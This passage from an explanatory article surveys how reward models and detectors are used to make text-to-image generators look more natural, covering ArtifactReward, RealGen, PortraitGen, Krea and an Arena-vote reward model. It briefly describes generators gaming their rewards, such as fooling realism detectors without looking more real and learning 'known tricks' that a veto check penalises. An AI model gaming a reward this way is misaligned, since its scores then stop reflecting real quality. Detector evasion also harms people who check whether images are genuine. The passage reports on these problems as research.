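The first question was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" The published example of an improved question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction for the model to ignore deliberate styles and surreal elements.

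On the 202 pairs of clean and faulty images, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161, the faulty one higher in 39, and both the same in two. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 68% for ImageReward. The 80% figure would be too favourable if any of these images had also been used to choose the question.

Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to five combinations of rewards on each of the two Janus-Pro models. GPT-4o's realism score rose in all ten cases, by 0.05 to 0.19, and its score for consistency with the prompt rose in nine. The aesthetics score fell in all six cases where the original reward included HPS, but in only one of the other four. ArtifactReward therefore seems to reduce faults and also counteract the strong colours that HPS encourages.

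A generator could still learn to make faults that the vision-language model overlooks. Lee, Millon and colleagues describe this problem in Krea's image generator in *Krea 2 Technical Report*. Training on aesthetics and prompt match alone could produce extra fingers, malformed limbs and distorted text, which general-purpose vision-language models often missed. The team trained a separate network to detect such errors.

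Even a good fault detector may not distinguish a snapshot from a studio portrait, since both can be free of faults. The improved question could also penalise some real snapshots, because direct flash or mixed street lighting can look irregular.

### Learning the difference between real and generated

A classifier that separates photographs from generated pictures is closer to what naturalness requires, and it doesn't need rankings. Suppose it learns from equal numbers of photographs and pictures from the base model, for the same prompts. The best possible classifier gives a picture this probability of being real:

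$$D(x,c) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{real}}(x\mid c)+p_{\text{base}}(x\mid c)}$$

Its log-odds are therefore

$$\log\frac{D(x,c)}{1-D(x,c)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x\mid c)}$$

Multiplied by $\beta$, this is exactly the reward that makes the ideal tuned generator reproduce the distribution of real photographs.

Half of the base model's pictures for a prompt were glossy, compared with one in five photographs. The ideal classifier therefore gives a glossy picture a 28.6% chance of being real and a plain one 61.5%. Tuning with the correct reward multiplies the probability of glossy pictures by 0.4 and that of plain ones by 1.6, so their shares become 20% and 80%, as in the photographs.

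This works only if the developer scales the reward correctly. If the reward is the log-odds and $\beta=0.1$, only about one picture in a million would be glossy, and the generator would make only what is most typical of photographs.

Ye and colleagues train RealGen with two of RealBench's detectors (Forensic-Chat and OmniAID) and a CLIP-based score for prompt match. They normalise the three scores, add them, and apply GRPO, first to train a language model that rewrites prompts and then to train the generator, FLUX.1-dev. Unlike Flow-GRPO, RealGen scores pictures from complete denoising runs, because detectors can misjudge the noisy, blurred pictures from shortened runs.

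This reward differs from the ideal one in three ways. The detectors learned from many generators, not only from the base model. They score whether a picture looks real, but not how common it should be for the prompt. Normalisation also discards the scale of the reward. RealGen could therefore make individual pictures look more real without matching the variety of photographs.

The gains on single pictures are large. Even without prompt rewriting, RealGen's pictures beat photographs more than three times as often as the base model's did, and the score GPT-5 gave single pictures rose from 43.0 to 92.8. In comparisons with other open generators, RealGen won 74.8% of the time, FLUX.1 Krea 66.4% and SRPO 64.3%.

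Realism and preference scores didn't conflict here. On prompts for photographs from the HPSv2 benchmark, RealGen had the highest HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 scores of the ten generators tested. This may be partly because most of RealGen's training data came from photographs that the HPSv3 project had selected for their beauty.

A generator can also learn to fool a detector without making its images look more real to people. For example, it could change the noise in a picture and leave waxy skin untouched. RealGen's average score from Effort, a detector not used in training, was more than twice the base model's, so RealGen did not merely exploit the detectors used as rewards. But the higher score could come from more convincing skin, more camera-like noise, or both.

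Effort's higher score also shows that training against some detectors made the generated pictures harder for another to recognise. This is a problem for people who use such detectors to check whether a picture is genuine. Ye and colleagues describe generation and detection as a "cat-and-mouse" game. Detector developers can retrain on the new pictures, but generator developers can then train against the improved detector.

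### Putting real photographs into the training group

GRPO normally compares only pictures the generator has just made. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PortraitGen* that this keeps the generator from learning what photographs look like, so they add one real photograph to each group of 11 generated portraits for the same prompt.

GRPO also requires the steps by which the generator could have produced each picture. PortraitGen therefore runs the generation process backwards, from the photograph to noise, and records the intermediate steps. The program can then calculate how probable those steps are under the generator and make them more likely, as it does for successful generated pictures.

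The team trained OmniReward on more than 90,000 portraits, which professional annotators marked from 0 to 2 for content, clarity, lighting and colour, and composition. Portraits with AI artifacts got a content mark of 0. The team trained a second reward model, AI-Portrait, on about 10,000 photographs, each paired with generated versions from three models. AI-Portrait picks the picture that looks more artificial, and each picture's share of wins becomes a reward.

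AI-Portrait was right on about 96% of 1,000 new pairs, for both artifacts and oily skin. But the training labels always marked the generated picture as more artificial, even if its skin looked fine. So this accuracy shows that the model can tell photographs from generated pictures, not that it can measure oiliness. The photographs came from social media, so the model might rely on compression or sharpness instead.

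If AI-Portrait ranks the photograph first and puts the other 11 pictures in a clear order, the photograph has an advantage of 1.59 and the best generated picture 1.30. The method therefore combines reinforcement learning with ordinary training on photographs. Neither the new rewards nor the photographs helped on their own:

| Training of FLUX.1-dev | Content mark, 0 to 2 | UnifiedReward's coherence mark |
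|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 3.79 |
| New rewards only | 0.51 | 3.79 |
| Photographs, with HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards | 0.61 | 3.78 |
| New rewards and photographs | 0.97 | 3.83 |

Li and colleagues explain that generated portraits in a group are often too similar for the rewards to separate, and that HPSv2.1 and CLIP can't score the photographs properly. The content mark comes from OmniReward, which was used in training, so it is not an independent test. The coherence mark, which covers structural distortions, comes from a separate model, but it barely changed. Oddly, training with OmniReward and no photographs lowered OmniReward's own content mark.

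The team also retrained RealGen's method for comparison and gave it a content score of 0.73. They write that it reduces oily skin but struggles with distorted bodies. This is plausible, since a detector can identify a generated picture from its texture without relying on errors in the hands.

Five students compared PortraitGen with FLUX.1-dev or DanceGRPO on 100 pairs of images and preferred PortraitGen for realism, aesthetics and prompt match. If the pairs were split evenly between the two comparisons, the study could reliably detect only win rates of about 70% or more. Shen and colleagues also tried SRPO with photographs instead of generated images and report a further gain in realism, again based on sample images.

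In all these methods, the choice of photographs determines what counts as natural. PortraitGen used strictly hand-selected photographs from social media, and OmniReward used mostly celebrity street photography and magazine pictures. A generator that learns from them may produce convincing fashion portraits but rarely show ordinary scenes, such as someone squinting at a bus stop.

### Does averaged taste produce the "AI look"?

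Krea blames the mixing of different people's preferences. In 2025, Krea and Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, released FLUX.1 Krea, which Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents as a way past the oversaturated "AI look". *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's argument that a model can serve one person's love of high fashion photography or another's love of minimalist drawings well, but that merging their choices gives a "marginal preference distribution" that satisfies neither.

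The Bradley-Terry formula shows when this happens. Suppose half of the raters like fashion photographs, half like minimalist drawings, and a generator makes photographs, drawings and a bland compromise equally often. Raters value their favourite style at 1, the compromise at 0 and the other style at −2. A fashion photograph then beats the compromise 73% of the time among its fans and 12% among the other raters, or 42.5% overall. The same holds for the drawings. With $\beta=0.1$, ideal tuning makes 91% of the pictures bland compromises, even though no rater likes them best.

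If raters instead value their favourite at 2 and the other style at −1, the compromise's share falls to about 2%. So averaging produces bland pictures only when people dislike the wrong style more strongly than they like the right one. It also cannot explain a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for attractive faces.

Krea's remedy was a smaller, more consistent dataset. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the team found that fewer than 1 million carefully chosen images worked better than large mixed collections, and that public preference data often led to symmetrical compositions, soft textures and bland framing. The team tuned the model on its own preference data with TPO, a variant of preference optimization. On Hacker News, Krea's Sangwu Lee wrote that plastic skin and similar faults were the biggest complaint about FLUX.1, and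 credited the new model's realism to careful selection of the fine-tuning images and preference data.

The results are promising for realism. On RealBench, FLUX.1 Krea's pictures beat photographs about three times as often as FLUX.1-dev's did. But Krea also selected the fine-tuning images, so this doesn't show how much the consistent preferences contributed. Shen and colleagues report that FLUX.1-dev with SRPO outperformed FLUX.1 Krea on the HPSv2 benchmark. SRPO trained for only about ten minutes on 32 GPUs and used a public preference score, so private preference data aren't the only way to improve realism.

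For Krea 2, Lee and colleagues extended the approach to the whole training process. They kept AI-generated images out of pretraining because even a small share biased the output. They used aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor images, because deliberate blur can lower an image's score as if it were a defect. Preference tuning began with automatically produced pairs and ended with judgments from Krea's staff, who knew the model's usual mistakes.

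The team also found that direct preference optimization often made both the preferred and the rejected picture less likely, which eventually caused fine-grained artifacts, so the team added an extra loss to limit this. The last stage used GRPO with separate rewards for aesthetics, prompt match, lettering and structural faults. According to an earlier version of Krea's report, the aesthetic reward came from an open vision-language model that the team fine-tuned on its own preference data.

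Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2 ranks among the ten best text-to-image models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but they don't give human ratings of realism before and after preference tuning. They also wanted the model to cover many styles, not just realistic ones. A team that wanted a single style could just as easily train a model to make every picture look like a film still.

### Five million votes with checks

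In October 2026, Ban and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach, using votes from as many people as possible. Their reward model starts from Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, and learns a Bradley-Terry score from about 5 million Arena votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026. The team removed careless voters. They also slightly varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the training images, which should make small colour changes less effective at raising the score.

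The reward model was not enough by itself. After FLUX.2-dev was trained only on the reward model's score, Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the tuned model's pictures to the base model's just 50.7% of the time. With Ideogram 4, the figure was 26.6%. The pictures gained generic decoration and lost requested content.

The full method therefore adds two checklists. The first has an average of 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt about whether the picture shows what the user asked for. If an object is missing, all questions about its colour or position also count as "no". The second penalises unrequested additions, but only for prompts that require strict adherence, such as a request for a spaceship with no background. It doesn't apply to "cat in red moccasins" because that prompt leaves the rest of the picture open.

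A separate check vetoes known tricks. Let $z$ be the preference score in standard deviations from the batch average, and let $v$ be 1 if the check finds a trick and 0 otherwise. The program replaces $z$ with

$$\bar z = z - v\max(z,0)$$

A picture with a score of 1.5 drops to 0 if it contains garbled lettering, while one with −0.8 stays at −0.8. The total reward is

$$R = \bar z + z_{\text{content}} + g\,z_{\text{additions}}$$

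where $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for others. Passing the veto check earns nothing, so the generator can't raise its reward by making dull pictures that merely pass.

The table shows how often Gemini preferred the tuned FLUX.2-dev to the base model, with either the new Arena reward model or PickScore as the preference score:

| Reward | Arena reward model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
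| With the content checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| With both checklists | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| With both checklists and the veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| With both checklists and a bonus for avoiding tricks | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Average of the models with and without the veto | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The veto changed which prompts the model did well on but did not raise its overall win rate. The version with the veto won more often because its images matched the prompt and had clean lettering. Averaging the two models' parameter changes combined some of their strengths.

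More votes also seemed to help. With both checklists and no veto, the win rate rose from 53.7% with a reward model trained on about 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full data. However, the Arena reward model's advantage over PickScore depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 chose the final model over its base 57.2% of the time after training with the Arena reward model and 62.3% after training with the much older PickScore. Each experiment used a single random seed.

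In blind votes on Arena, people also preferred the tuned models to their base models. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 to 1202 points after tuning, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with its base model. Ideogram 4 gained 19.5 points, which corresponds to winning about 53%. Training on averaged taste can therefore improve even strong generators when other rewards limit its side effects, though this doesn't refute Krea's claim that a narrower audience would prefer something else.

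The evidence for naturalness is much weaker. Arena voters choose the picture they prefer, and the checklists cover prompt match rather than realism. The veto penalizes garbled lettering, and photographic pictures when the prompt asks for another style, but it does not check for waxy skin or cinematic light in a picture that should look like a snapshot. As with Flow-GRPO, the training pictures may also lack fine texture, since they are 512 by 512 pixels and made in 10 steps. A developer could add a veto for artificial-looking skin when the prompt asks for a photograph, but Ban and colleagues did not test one.
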